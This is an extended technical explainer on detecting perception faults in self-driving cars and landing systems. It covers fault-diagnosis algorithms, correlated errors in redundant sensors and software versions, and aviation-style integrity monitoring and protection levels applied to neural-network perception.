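One algorithm that Antonante and colleagues tested searches for the smallest set of faults that could explain the failed tests. For the readings 46, 46 and 40, it identifies the third sensor as faulty, because the other explanation requires two faults. This is the right choice if faults are rare and independent, but the algorithm picks the wrong sensor if the first two share an error.

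Another algorithm uses probabilities. For each test and failure, it learns from labelled examples how likely the test is to detect the failure (*d*) and how likely it is to raise a false alarm (*a*). In the model they used, which they call Noisy-OR, the probability that a test passes is

*P*(pass) = Πᵢ (1 − *d*ᵢ) if failure *i* is present, or (1 − *a*ᵢ) if it is not

The algorithm then looks for the combination of failures that best explains all the test results, including how common each failure is.

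Noisy-OR handles shared mistakes badly. Suppose a test has a 90% chance of detecting a missed object in either the camera or the LiDAR list, and a 2% chance of a false alarm for each. If only the camera misses the object, the probability of a pass is 0.1 × 0.98, or 9.8%. If both miss it, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, but the test will almost certainly pass because the two lists agree. The framework permits other models, so a developer could give this case its own probability if there were enough data to estimate it.

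They also trained graph neural networks, which learn directly from examples to predict the failures from the test results.

### Results in a driving simulator

Antonante and colleagues tested these methods in ten simulated scenarios, including an overturned truck, a hidden pedestrian and two turkeys on the road. They defined three kinds of failure for each of Apollo's four object lists: a missing or phantom object, an object more than 2.5 m from its true position, and an object with the wrong class. They also defined one failure for each module, for a total of 16 failures. Eighteen tests compared every pair of lists for each kind of list failure.

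The test for missing or phantom objects only compared the number of objects in each list. If the LiDAR list contains a car and a pedestrian, and the camera list contains the car and a phantom, both contain two objects and the test passes. The position test may still catch the error if the phantom is far enough from the pedestrian.

The table shows the percentage of failures that each method correctly judged to be present or absent.

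| Method | Outputs | Modules | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame everything covered by a failed test | 89.1 | 72.1 | 84.9 |
| Blame whichever module is considered less reliable | 94.7 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| Smallest set of faults | 93.7 | 83.2 | 91.1 |
| Probabilities | 96.7 | 83.0 | 93.3 |
| Best graph neural network | 96.5 | 82.0 | 92.8 |

The probabilistic method was best overall, but only 0.9 points better than a simple ranking of the modules by reliability. At 93.3% accuracy, a monitor that judges 16 failures makes about one wrong judgement each time it runs.

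The accuracy figures also overstate how well failures were detected, because most failures were absent most of the time. The probabilistic method found 67% of the failures, and 85% of the failures it reported were real. Together with its 96.7% accuracy on outputs, these figures imply that output failures were present only about 7% of the time. A monitor that never reported a failure would therefore have been about 93% accurate on outputs.

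The simpler methods did at least as well as the probabilistic method at detecting whether anything was wrong. For outputs, every method was 86% to 89% accurate. For modules, the probabilistic method was 65% accurate, compared with 89% for both simple rules and the method that finds the smallest set of faults. The probabilistic method can treat a failed test as a false alarm, while the others treat any failed test as evidence of a fault. A developer who only needs to know when to slow down may not need the more complex method.

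Antonante and colleagues also derived a limit on the average number of mistakes on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average mistakes on new data ≤ average in the sample + *N* √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*))

where *N* is the number of failures and *n* the number of samples. For the 12 output failures and 95% confidence, the added margin is 0.4 mistakes with 1,650 samples and 1.3 with 165. They collected 1,650 samples in total and used 165 for testing. The formula assumes independent samples from the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. Samples taken 0.3 seconds apart in the same ten scenarios are unlikely to be independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

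A further scenario, not used for training, showed that an extra sensor can expose a missed detection, but that the checks can fail when every sensor with the object in view misses it. A deer crossed the road ahead of the car. The radar detected it but the camera did not, so a test failed and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. As the car approached, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the LiDAR's. Neither the LiDAR nor the camera detected it, so no test failed and the alarm stopped. The alarm returned when the deer came back into the radar's view.

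In ten runs at different times of day and in different weather, the monitor raised the alarm an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms. The car was travelling at 8.4 m/s and needed only 1.4 seconds to stop, but the monitor wasn't connected to the brakes. Antonante and colleagues point out that the gap in the alarm could be closed if the monitor took into account that a deer present a moment ago is unlikely to have vanished. That would not have helped if the radar had never detected the deer.

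### Making hidden errors observable

A vehicle can reveal an unobservable error only with information that the error doesn't affect in the same way, such as a new kind of measurement. Suppose all three distance sensors read 46 m and the vehicle adds a fourth, based on a different principle, that reads 40 m. The estimate becomes 44.5 m, with residuals of 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and −4.5. The error is now detectable, but the correct sensor looks like the faulty one. The software must account for the possibility that the first three sensors share an error to interpret the alarm properly.

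A known reference object can reveal an error that all the sensors share, which comparing them with one another would miss. If a signpost is known to be exactly 40 m away and all the sensors read 46 m, they are all off by 6 m. But the vehicle must know its own position without relying on those sensors. If it used them to locate itself, it could place itself 6 m too far back, and the readings would match the distance it expected. A signpost check also detects only errors that affect signposts, so it can't show that a detector doesn't recognise deer.

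Deliberately moving the vehicle can reveal an error that changes with the vehicle's position. Suppose the vehicle drives 10 m towards the parked car, measured by counting wheel rotations. If the sensors always read 15% too far, their readings fall from 46 m to 34.5 m. That is a change of 11.5 m instead of 10 m, so the error is detectable. If they always read 6 m too far, the readings fall from 46 m to 36 m, which matches the distance driven, and the error stays hidden. *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction* finds that biases that are undetectable in a linear model can become identifiable in a nonlinear one, because their effects vary as the state changes. A small sideways movement might be enough to expose the printed pedestrian on the bus, since a flat picture and a real person look different from a new angle.

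A vehicle can sometimes detect a distance error later. For example, it may estimate that a parked car is 46 m away, then find from its wheel rotations that it travelled only 40 m to reach the car. Driving 40 m at 15 m/s takes 2.7 seconds, which may be too late for the decision that used the wrong distance, but the vehicle can correct later measurements and the developer can add the case to the calibration data. If the detector never finds a pedestrian, someone has to notice her in the recording.

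## How much protection do redundant sensors and models give?

A second sensor or model can make up for an error only if it doesn't make the same error. If two detectors fail for unrelated reasons, a vehicle that uses both will rarely miss an object. In practice they often fail together, because fog, an unusual object or a gap in the training data can cause both to fail. Errors that share a cause in this way are called common-cause errors. Even a small share of them removes most of the benefit calculated by assuming that the detectors fail independently.

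### Multiplying miss rates

Suppose a vehicle has two channels, each a sensor with its own software, and reacts if either reports an object. Each channel misses one object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Now suppose 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that also defeats the other channel. These shared misses occur ten times in a million (0.001 × 0.01). The other misses still coincide by chance about once in a million, so the joint rate is about 11 in a million. For a miss rate *p* and a shared fraction β, the formula is

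*P*(both miss) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

A third channel with the same weakness would leave the rate at about ten in a million, although multiplication predicts one in a billion.

Researchers often report the correlation ρ between two channels' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If both channels have the same miss rate,

*P*(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

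In the example, ρ is only 0.01, but the joint miss rate is 11 times what it would be if the channels were independent. If ρ were 0.6, the joint miss rate would be about 600 in a million, and the second channel would prevent only 40% of the first channel's misses.

Combining two channels also reduces only one kind of error at a time. A vehicle that reacts to either channel brakes for the phantom objects from both. If it brakes only when both agree, it rarely brakes for phantom objects but misses almost two real objects in 1,000. A majority vote among three independent channels reduces both kinds of error and lowers misses to about three in a million.

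### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of independence used conventional software. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two universities each write the same program without discussing it. The program determines from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

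The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed together.

Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Some supporters of multi-version software criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately. The original paper claims only that redundancy may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts.

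Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Many programs had calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

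Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. One very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for 218 of the 387 average, and any two of the others outvoted it almost every time. Voting didn't remove mistakes that several programs shared, so the worst groups of three still failed 419 tests.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

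Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(*x*) be the fraction of all programs written for a task that would fail on input *x*. Later work, such as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, calls this the difficulty of the input. If a developer picks two programs at random,

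*P*(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The failures are independent only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to detect, perhaps because they wear dark clothes at night. Each detector misses 10% of these pedestrians and no others, so its overall miss rate is one in 1,000. Two detectors both miss 10% × 10% of the hard cases, or one pedestrian in 10,000 overall. Multiplying their overall miss rates gives one in 1,000,000, which is 100 times too low even though the detectors share no software.

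Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a majority vote would need. In their example, a single program fails on about two inputs in 10,000, and the system may fail on at most one in a billion. If programs failed independently, five would be enough, but with the assumed variation in difficulty it takes 17. Voting makes failure more likely on inputs where more than half of all programs fail. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority vote of three fails 64.8% of the time.

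Sensors of different types can do better than this, because their hard cases may differ. For channels A and B, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

*P*(both miss) = average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Suppose a camera misses objects only in the dark and a radar misses them only next to metal barriers. If those conditions never occur together, the two sensors never miss the same object, so the covariance of their misses is negative and the pair does better than it would if the misses were independent. If both sensors also have trouble in heavy rain, the covariance rises.

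Testing can make channels more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the differences between them. Knight and Leveson gave each program its own set of 200 acceptance tests so that a common set would not filter out shared faults.

### Errors shared by learned models

Learned models can have strongly correlated errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) tested networks that classify small images. Even networks with different training data, architectures and starting weights had an error correlation close to 0.60. If two such networks are each wrong on 1% of images, both are wrong on about 0.6%, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent.

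They then trained groups of up to five networks with a penalty for making the same errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it also made the individual networks less accurate. To imitate different sensors, they gave each network a different two-dimensional view of a three-dimensional digit. This reduced the correlation more effectively, though not enough to match independent networks. These were small academic tasks, so the figure of 0.60 may not hold for driving.

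*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) gives limits on what voting among detectors can achieve. Suppose an image shows a person whom two detectors both find, a bicycle that only one finds and a dog that neither finds. A voting rule that keeps every unanimous detection finds the person and may find the bicycle, but no voting rule can find the dog, so such a rule finds one or two of the three objects.

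### Camera and LiDAR misses

Cao, Jaber and colleagues measured how often a camera detector and a LiDAR detector miss the same objects in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026). They ran both detectors on the nuScenes city drives and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The table gives the percentage missed. The last two columns are calculated from their results.

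| Distance | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss | Both, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6 | 39.8 | 31.2 | 21.3 | 0.40 |
| 0–10 m | 18.7 | 15.6 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5 | 31.0 | 19.7 | 13.2 | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1 | 42.9 | 35.2 | 26.6 | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1 | 62.1 | 58.3 | 47.9 | 0.51 |

Adding the LiDAR to the camera raised the share of objects found from 46.4% to 68.8%. If the two sensors had missed objects independently, the share would have been 78.7%. Their misses are correlated partly because faraway objects are hard for both sensors. The correlation remains within each distance band, so the detectors must share other difficulties too.

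The miss rates look high partly because the labels include distant and mostly hidden objects, and because a badly placed box counts as a miss. Better detectors lowered the share of objects that both missed. The study did not include radar, and its data can't separate the effects of weather and lighting.

The two sensors also complement each other. The camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that distance affects camera detectors more, while a pedestrian's speed and other attributes affect LiDAR detectors more.

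### Weather, labels, training data and fusion code

Weather can correlate the errors of two sensors that are otherwise independent. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss one object in 1,000 in clear air and one in 20 in fog, and 1% of objects appear in fog. They would both miss the same object about 26 times in a million, 25 of them in fog. Multiplying their average miss rates would predict about two. A second camera would probably have the same trouble in fog, but a radar might not.

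A different sensor can't correct errors caused by shared labels. If annotators never mark people in wheelchairs as pedestrians, camera and LiDAR detectors trained on those labels will both learn to ignore these people. Separate teams of annotators could help if they don't work from the same faulty instructions.

Training data can leave the same gap even if every label is correct. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a backup sensor can help when a camera breaks, but not when a known kind of object looks or behaves unlike the training examples. An overturned truck, for instance, has an unfamiliar shape in both camera and LiDAR data.

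Fusion code, which combines the sensors' data, can introduce a fault even when the sensors work correctly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes frozen or delayed data and calibration errors that spoil the combined result while each sensor still appears healthy. *FlowCalib* (2026) gives an example in which turning the LiDAR 3° one way causes the same misalignment as turning the camera 3° the other way, so the misalignment doesn't show which sensor is wrong. A 3° error shifts an object 50 m away by 2.6 m.

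Fusion can also pass on one sensor's mistakes. In *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), combining the sensors reduced missed detections to about 0.25% to 0.30% in two tests, but a phantom object from the radar became a phantom person in the combined output. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that fusion methods rely mainly on LiDAR, so a LiDAR fault does more damage than a camera fault. The camera may therefore be a weak backup in such systems.

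### Estimating accuracy without labels

Without ground truth, software has to estimate its own performance, as Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman explain in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*. One way is to measure how often several models agree.

Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a traffic light is red. Both answers are equally common, each model is equally accurate on both, and their errors are independent. Two models agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂, the agreement rate is

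*A*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

With *e* = 2*a* − 1 for each model, this becomes 2*A*₁₂ − 1 = *e*₁*e*₂. The three pairs give three such equations, and solving them gives

*e*₁² = (2*A*₁₂ − 1)(2*A*₁₃ − 1) / (2*A*₂₃ − 1)

For example, agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% give *e*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So *e*₁ is 0.8 and the first model is 90% accurate. The other two are 80% and 70% accurate. The equations have a mirror solution in which the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%, because reversing every answer doesn't change the agreement. A developer can rule this out by assuming that the models are usually better than guessing.

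Suppose three models are each 90% accurate and always make the same mistakes. They agree every time, so the formula gives each an accuracy of 100%. The same limit applies to residuals. Partly correlated errors also inflate the estimate. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, they agree 92.8% of the time and the formula gives an accuracy of 96.3%, so the estimated error rate is less than half the true rate.

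A similar method estimates how many objects two detectors both missed. If the detectors miss objects independently, the camera should find the same share of the objects the LiDAR found as of all objects. In the results of Cao and colleagues, the camera found 46.4 of every 100 objects, the LiDAR found 60.2, and both found 37.8. The camera found 63% of the objects the LiDAR found, so the estimated total is 46.4 / 0.63, or about 74. Together the detectors found 68.8 objects, which leaves an estimated five that both missed. According to the labels, both missed about 31.

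### The case for separate channels

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argues for separate channels because nobody can test a complete system for long enough. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by researchers at the company, aims for at most one accident caused by hardware, software or sensing errors per billion hours. Showing this directly would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year, which the researchers call unrealistic.

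*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) proposes two complete channels, one with cameras and one with radar and LiDAR, each able to support safe driving alone. The usual design combines data from all the sensors into a single picture of the surroundings, so mud on one lens can corrupt the whole picture. The paper puts the probability of a crash for a human driver at about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If each channel is only as reliable as a human driver and the two fail independently, the probability that both fail is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

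Testing each channel separately would require far less driving. According to a formula from Gottschalk and colleagues, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure. If two channels are independent, each needs only about 117,000 hours of testing.

The 2017 paper gives physical reasons for its assumption. Radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, which are unlikely to affect a camera. Fog affects both camera and LiDAR, but it may cause the camera to miss an object and the LiDAR to detect a false one from particles in the air. The assumption is also "one-sided", since it allows joint errors to be rarer than independence predicts but not much more common.

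These are good reasons to expect low correlation, but meeting the target requires extremely low correlation. Each channel in the example is allowed to fail about once in 32,000 hours. If one in 1,000 of those failures has a shared cause, the joint failure rate is 33 times the target. Running both channels together for 117,000 hours without a joint failure would show only that joint failures occur less often than once in about 39,000 hours. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates.

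Supporters of separate channels therefore have to show that each channel has a low miss rate and count how often both fail together on the same roads, including in conditions that are difficult for both. They also need evidence that the channels don't share labels, training data or software that could make them fail together. Even then, part of the argument will rest on engineering judgement.

### The case for cameras alone

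Tesla is the best-known company to pursue self-driving with cameras and without LiDAR or radar. Supporters of this approach argue that people drive mainly by sight and that roads, signs and signals are designed to be seen. Cameras are also cheap enough to put on millions of cars, which can then collect examples of rare situations. Another sensor adds cost and needs calibration, and the software must resolve conflicts between its readings and those of the other sensors.

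Some of the evidence above supports the argument for leaving out extra sensors. A radar phantom can end up in the combined output, and LiDAR finds fewer of the objects the camera misses than it would if their errors were independent. Knight and Leveson also note that redundancy can make a system less reliable because it adds components that can fail. But in the study by Cao and colleagues, LiDAR found about 42% of the objects that the camera missed, and a system without LiDAR would lose those detections.

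Several cameras with overlapping views protect against a broken lens or a loose cable. They offer little protection against darkness, glare or fog, which can affect all of them at once, or against an error in a network that processes all their images. The developer of a camera-only design therefore can't multiply the cameras' miss rates to get the system's miss rate, and has to show that the whole system is safe enough.

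A large fleet makes such a test more realistic than it was for Mobileye. Eight million cars driven for an hour a day would accumulate about three billion hours in a year. But a major software update changes the system being tested, and a supervising driver may prevent the crashes that would reveal its errors. The developer must also show that the car detects when its cameras' view is too poor and slows down in time. This is the issue in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's system in reduced visibility.

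## How does integrity monitoring work for learned perception?

Integrity monitoring determines, while a vehicle is moving, whether its position estimate is safe to use. It combines a consistency check with a calculation of the largest error the check could have missed. Engineers developed the method for aircraft that navigate by satellite, and researchers have since adapted it to systems in which a neural network supplies the measurements.

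### The terms used in aviation

A satellite receiver can't measure its own position error, so it compares a bound on that error, called the protection level, with the largest error the operation can tolerate, called the alert limit. The receiver computes the protection level from the satellites in view, and the error should exceed it only with a stated, very small probability. If the protection level is below the alert limit, the crew can use the position. If not, the position is unavailable and they need another navigation aid. Availability is the share of time the position is usable.

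*Protection level*, a page from Europe's satellite correction service EGNOS, describes the horizontal protection level as the radius of a circle around the true position that should contain the indicated position. The vertical protection level is the equivalent for height. In a performance report on WAAS, the American counterpart of EGNOS, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, counts one kind of vertically guided approach as available when the horizontal protection level is under 40 m and the vertical one is under 50 m.

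The European Space Agency (ESA) defines the time to alert as the longest permitted delay between when the error first exceeds the alert limit and when the warning is given. The error may first exceed the limit long after the fault began. Inside GNSS's *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes* defines integrity risk as the maximum allowable probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without an alert in that time. The international standard that ESA quotes allows the error to exceed the protection level for 5.2 consecutive seconds in fewer than one in five million approaches.

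Engineers check a system afterwards by plotting the actual error on the horizontal axis and the protection level on the vertical axis, with one point for each moment. This requires knowing the true position, for example by placing the receiver at a surveyed spot. The table gives invented points for an alert limit of 50 m.

| Actual error | Protection level | Region of the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 20 m | Available, and the bound holds |
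| 3 m | 60 m | Unavailable, although the position was good |
| 30 m | 20 m | Misleading |
| 70 m | 20 m | Hazardously misleading |
| 70 m | 60 m | Unavailable, so the crew has a warning |

In the third row, the error exceeds the bound but is still tolerable. In the fourth, the crew trusts a position that is dangerously wrong. These names follow ESA, but an account of lessons from WAAS published by the National Academies calls any error above the protection level hazardously misleading, so counts from different sources may not be comparable. The algorithm starts with a list of the events that could harm a user, which the same account describes as the most important need in developing WAAS and, at first, the most neglected.

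### The algorithm, with three distance sensors

The best-known version for satellite receivers is Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM). A receiver solves for four unknowns: its three coordinates and its clock error. Six satellites provide two more measurements than unknowns, so a fault can leave a residual in two independent directions. The earlier example with the parked car works the same way, because three sensors measuring one distance also provide two extra measurements.

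Suppose each sensor has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 m and is faulty in one of every 10,000 measurements. The developer allows a dangerous, undetected error in six of every ten million measurements, and splits this allowance equally between ordinary noise and faults.

The first step is to list the fault hypotheses, which here are "no fault", "A is faulty", "B is faulty" and "C is faulty". If faults are independent, two sensors fail together about three times in 100 million. That uses only 5% of the risk budget, so the developer can leave double faults off the list. But if just 1% of faults hit two sensors at once, double faults occur three times in a million, which is five times the whole budget.

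Next comes the test statistic, the overall size of the residual:

*R* = √(*r*₁² + *r*₂² + *r*₃²)

Without a fault, *R* exceeds a threshold *T* with probability exp(−*T*²/2). For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, *T* is √(2 ln 100,000), or 4.8 m. The readings 40, 40 and 46 from the earlier example have residuals of −2, −2 and 4, so *R* is 4.9 m, which exceeds *T* and triggers the alarm. At ten independent tests per second, healthy sensors would cause one false alarm about every 2.8 hours.

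The developer then works out how often the test may miss a fault. A single fault occurs in three of every 10,000 measurements, and undetected faults are allowed in three of every ten million. The test may therefore miss at most one fault in 1,000.

A fault of size *f* in one sensor shifts the average by *f*/3 and leaves a residual of √(2/3) × *f*, or about 0.82*f*. The ratio of the two is 0.41. This ratio, called the slope, is high for faults that do a lot of damage and leave little trace. To be missed only once in 1,000, a fault must leave a residual about 3.1 m above the threshold, because noise hides that much once in 1,000 cases. The largest shift that the developer has to allow for is

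0.41 × (4.8 + 3.1) = 3.2 m

The worst case considered here is a fault of about 9.7 m in one sensor. Larger faults would shift the estimate further, but the test misses them less than once in 1,000 times. The test misses smaller faults more often, but they shift the estimate less.

Ordinary noise comes on top. The average of three readings has a standard deviation of 0.58 m, and it is off by more than 5.1 times that, or 3.0 m, only three times in ten million. The protection level is the sum, 6.2 m. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, which applies the same algorithm to camera images, gives the general formula:

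protection level = largest slope × λ + *K* × σ

Here λ is the residual of a fault that the test misses at the permitted rate (4.8 + 3.1 in the example), σ is the standard deviation of the estimate, and *K* is the multiplier for ordinary noise.

The last step compares the protection level with the alert limit, the largest error the car can tolerate. If the car plans to stop 8 m short of the parked car, the alert limit is 8 m. The protection level is below that, so the car may use the distance estimate. If one sensor drops out, the slope rises to 0.71 and the protection level to about 9 m. This exceeds the alert limit, so the estimate is unavailable even if the two remaining sensors are exactly right.

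The protection level does not depend on the sensor readings, which only determine whether the test passes. If all three sensors share a 10 m error, there is no residual, so the test passes and the protection level stays at 6.2 m. The protection level does not account for this case because the list of hypotheses did not include a fault in all three sensors.

Solution separation, another version of RAIM, recomputes the estimate without each suspect sensor in turn. For readings of 40, 40 and 46 m, the full average is 42 m. Leaving out the third sensor changes it by 2 m, and leaving out either of the others changes it by 1 m. Each hypothesis about which sensors are faulty needs its own estimate, so the work grows quickly. Thirty measurements with up to two faults give 465 hypotheses.

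In *Solution Separation-based Integrity Monitor for Integrated GNSS/IMU/Camera Navigation*, Bosdelekidis, Johansen and colleagues used a neural network to shorten the list of fault hypotheses. The network predicts from a sequence of images whether the camera's position estimate is about to go wrong. The monitor searches for the faulty frames only when the network predicts a problem. In tests on recorded city drives, the resulting protection levels bounded the error about as well as those from the full list.

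### Runway corners instead of satellites

The runway-corner network mentioned earlier, which also predicts variances, is part of a landing system that Valentin and colleagues published in 2025. The system uses the corners the way satellite navigation uses satellites, as reference points with known positions. It estimates the aircraft position and orientation that would put the corners where the network detects them in the image.

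The network takes a 224-by-224-pixel crop containing the runway. For each runway corner, it produces a coarse grid of scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The predicted corner is the average of the grid positions, weighted by those probabilities. If two neighbouring cells have probabilities of 25% and 75%, the corner lies three quarters of the way from the first to the second, so a coarse grid can still give a position finer than one pixel.

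After solving for the aircraft's position, the software projects the known corners back into the image and compares them with the predicted ones. It divides each difference by the predicted standard deviation, so a two-pixel difference counts for a lot when the network claims half a pixel and for little when it claims four. The sum of squares is the test statistic. (The printed algorithm rejects an image when its residual is likely, the reverse of what the text describes, so this is presumably a misprint.)

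Valentin and colleagues trained their networks on 10,093 images from LARD, a public collection of mostly synthetic runway images, and validated them on 1,261. The average corner error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the network, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for a conventional output layer. The system ran at 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop. The predicted standard deviations were slightly too small, and raising them by about 20% would have fully calibrated them on the validation images.

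They tested the monitor with one artificial fault, modelled on a case where the network had placed the far end of a runway 184 m too close. When they introduced an error of this size into all the validation images, the residuals were clearly separate from the ordinary ones. Smaller errors are harder to detect, and the experiment doesn't show the size at which detection would begin to fail. The crops came from the labels, so the test also assumed that an earlier stage had found the runway.

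Calibration directly affects such a monitor's alarm threshold and protection level. Suppose the three distance sensors have 1 m of noise but report 0.5 m. The threshold falls from 4.8 m to 2.4 m, and about one healthy measurement in 18 causes an alarm. The protection level halves to 3.1 m, although the risk budget would require about 5.2 m. If the sensors instead report 2 m, the threshold doubles to 9.6 m and the test misses more faults. Valentin and colleagues prefer slight underconfidence, saying it keeps the test sensitive, but their own explanation of the test implies that it makes the test less sensitive. A better reason to prefer it is that it widens the protection level.

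### From a fault test to a protection level

The 2025 system could reject an image but could not bound the error that might remain in the images it accepted. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026), partly by the same researchers, adds that bound. It uses a simulated runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, one pixel of noise in each coordinate, and an assumed fault rate of 1 in 10,000 for each corner. The integrity risk and the false-alarm rate are both 1 in 100,000.

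| Direction | Corners only, 2 km away | Orientation already known, 2 km away |
|---|---|---|
| Along the runway | Over 700 m | Under 140 m |
| Sideways and vertical | Tens of metres | About 2.5 m and 6 m |

The bound along the runway is large because, when the runway is seen from straight ahead, moving closer changes the image in almost the same way as tilting the nose. At a distance of 2 km, the bound is 700 m, compared with the FAA's horizontal limit of 40 m for WAAS approaches. The 700 m figure is also doubtful, because the method treats the camera's geometry as linear near the estimate, which is hardly true over hundreds of metres.

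If another instrument supplies the aircraft's orientation, the bounds shrink to the values in the last column, but that calculation treats the orientation as exact. A complete system would have to add the instrument's errors, because an orientation error of 0.1° displaces a point 2 km away by 3.5 m, more than half of the vertical bound.

Using more points on the runway also tightens the bound. At a distance of 1 km, the bound along the runway falls from over 400 m with four points to under 26 m with 30. In theory, once there are many points, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they aren't if the network mistakes the edge of a taxiway for the edge of the runway, because every point on that side is then wrong together.

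With four corners and six unknowns, the method can cover faults in only one corner at a time. The misplaced far end in the 2025 experiment moves two corners, so this protection level doesn't cover it, even though the residual test happened to detect it. Covering any two faulty points requires at least five points.

The study is entirely simulated and includes no neural network. Its risk of 1 in 100,000 is 50 times what the aviation standard allows, even before accounting for the many images in a single approach. According to the paper, operational use would require bounding the real network's fault rate and checking its calibration.

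### Protection levels from a camera and a 3D map

An earlier adaptation of integrity monitoring uses neural networks to estimate the whole distribution of the error, without fault hypotheses. In *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization*, Gupta and Gao (2021) wanted to bound a car's position error in streets where buildings block or reflect satellite signals. The car has a camera, a 3D map made with LiDAR and a rough estimate of its position.

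The software draws the map as it would look from the estimated position. A network called CMRNet compares this drawing with the camera image and predicts how far off the estimate is. A second network, CovarianceNet, predicts the variance of that prediction.

To find out how far they can trust the first network, Gupta and Gao run it 24 times from different starting points, each within 1 m and 5° of the estimate. Suppose one starting point lies 0.6 m to the right of the estimate, and the network places it 0.9 m to the right of the true position. By this result, the estimate is 0.3 m too far right. If all 24 runs give an error close to 0.3 m, the network is at least consistent. Scattered results mean that it is performing poorly on the scene.

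The software turns each answer into a bell curve with the predicted variance, then adds the curves together, giving outliers less weight. If the median answer is 0.3 m and half of the answers lie within 0.1 m of it, an answer of 0.9 m gets about 2% of the weight of one at the median. The protection level is the distance from zero that leaves at most half of the permitted risk in each tail of the combined curve.

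The training set was 11,455 images from the KITTI recordings of drives around Karlsruhe, and the test set was a drive left out of training. The integrity risk was 1%, so the error should exceed the protection level at most once in 100 cases. The bound gap is the average difference between the protection level and the error when the system is available and the bound holds.

| Result | Sideways | Along the road | Vertical |
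|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm limit | 0.85 m | 1.50 m | 1.47 m |
| Bound fails, using predicted variance only | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Bound fails, full method | 1% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Bound gap, full method | 0.49 m | 0.77 m | 0.38 m |
| False-alarm figure, full method | 47% | 40% | 14% |

The network's own variance was overconfident by a factor of up to five, and the 24 starting points corrected this. Many of the remaining failures occurred when the protection level was already above the alarm limit, so the car would have had a warning. The 47% false-alarm figure is a weighted share of all alarms, not the share of time the system was unavailable, though Gupta and Gao still call it a shortcoming.

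A risk of 1% is far higher than aviation allows. At ten estimates per second, the bound would fail once every ten seconds on average. With a lower target risk, either the failure rate did not fall to match, or the bounds and the number of false alarms grew considerably.

The test also used artificial position estimates, which Gupta and Gao made by randomly displacing the true position by up to 2 m. It therefore did not include larger errors, such as placing the car in the next street. They built the map from the same drives as the camera images, so the test did not include changes to the scene either, such as a new building site or a parked lorry. All 24 outputs come from one network and one image. If a row of identical windows causes the same error from every starting point, the outputs agree and the protection level is small despite the error.

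### Errors with heavy tails

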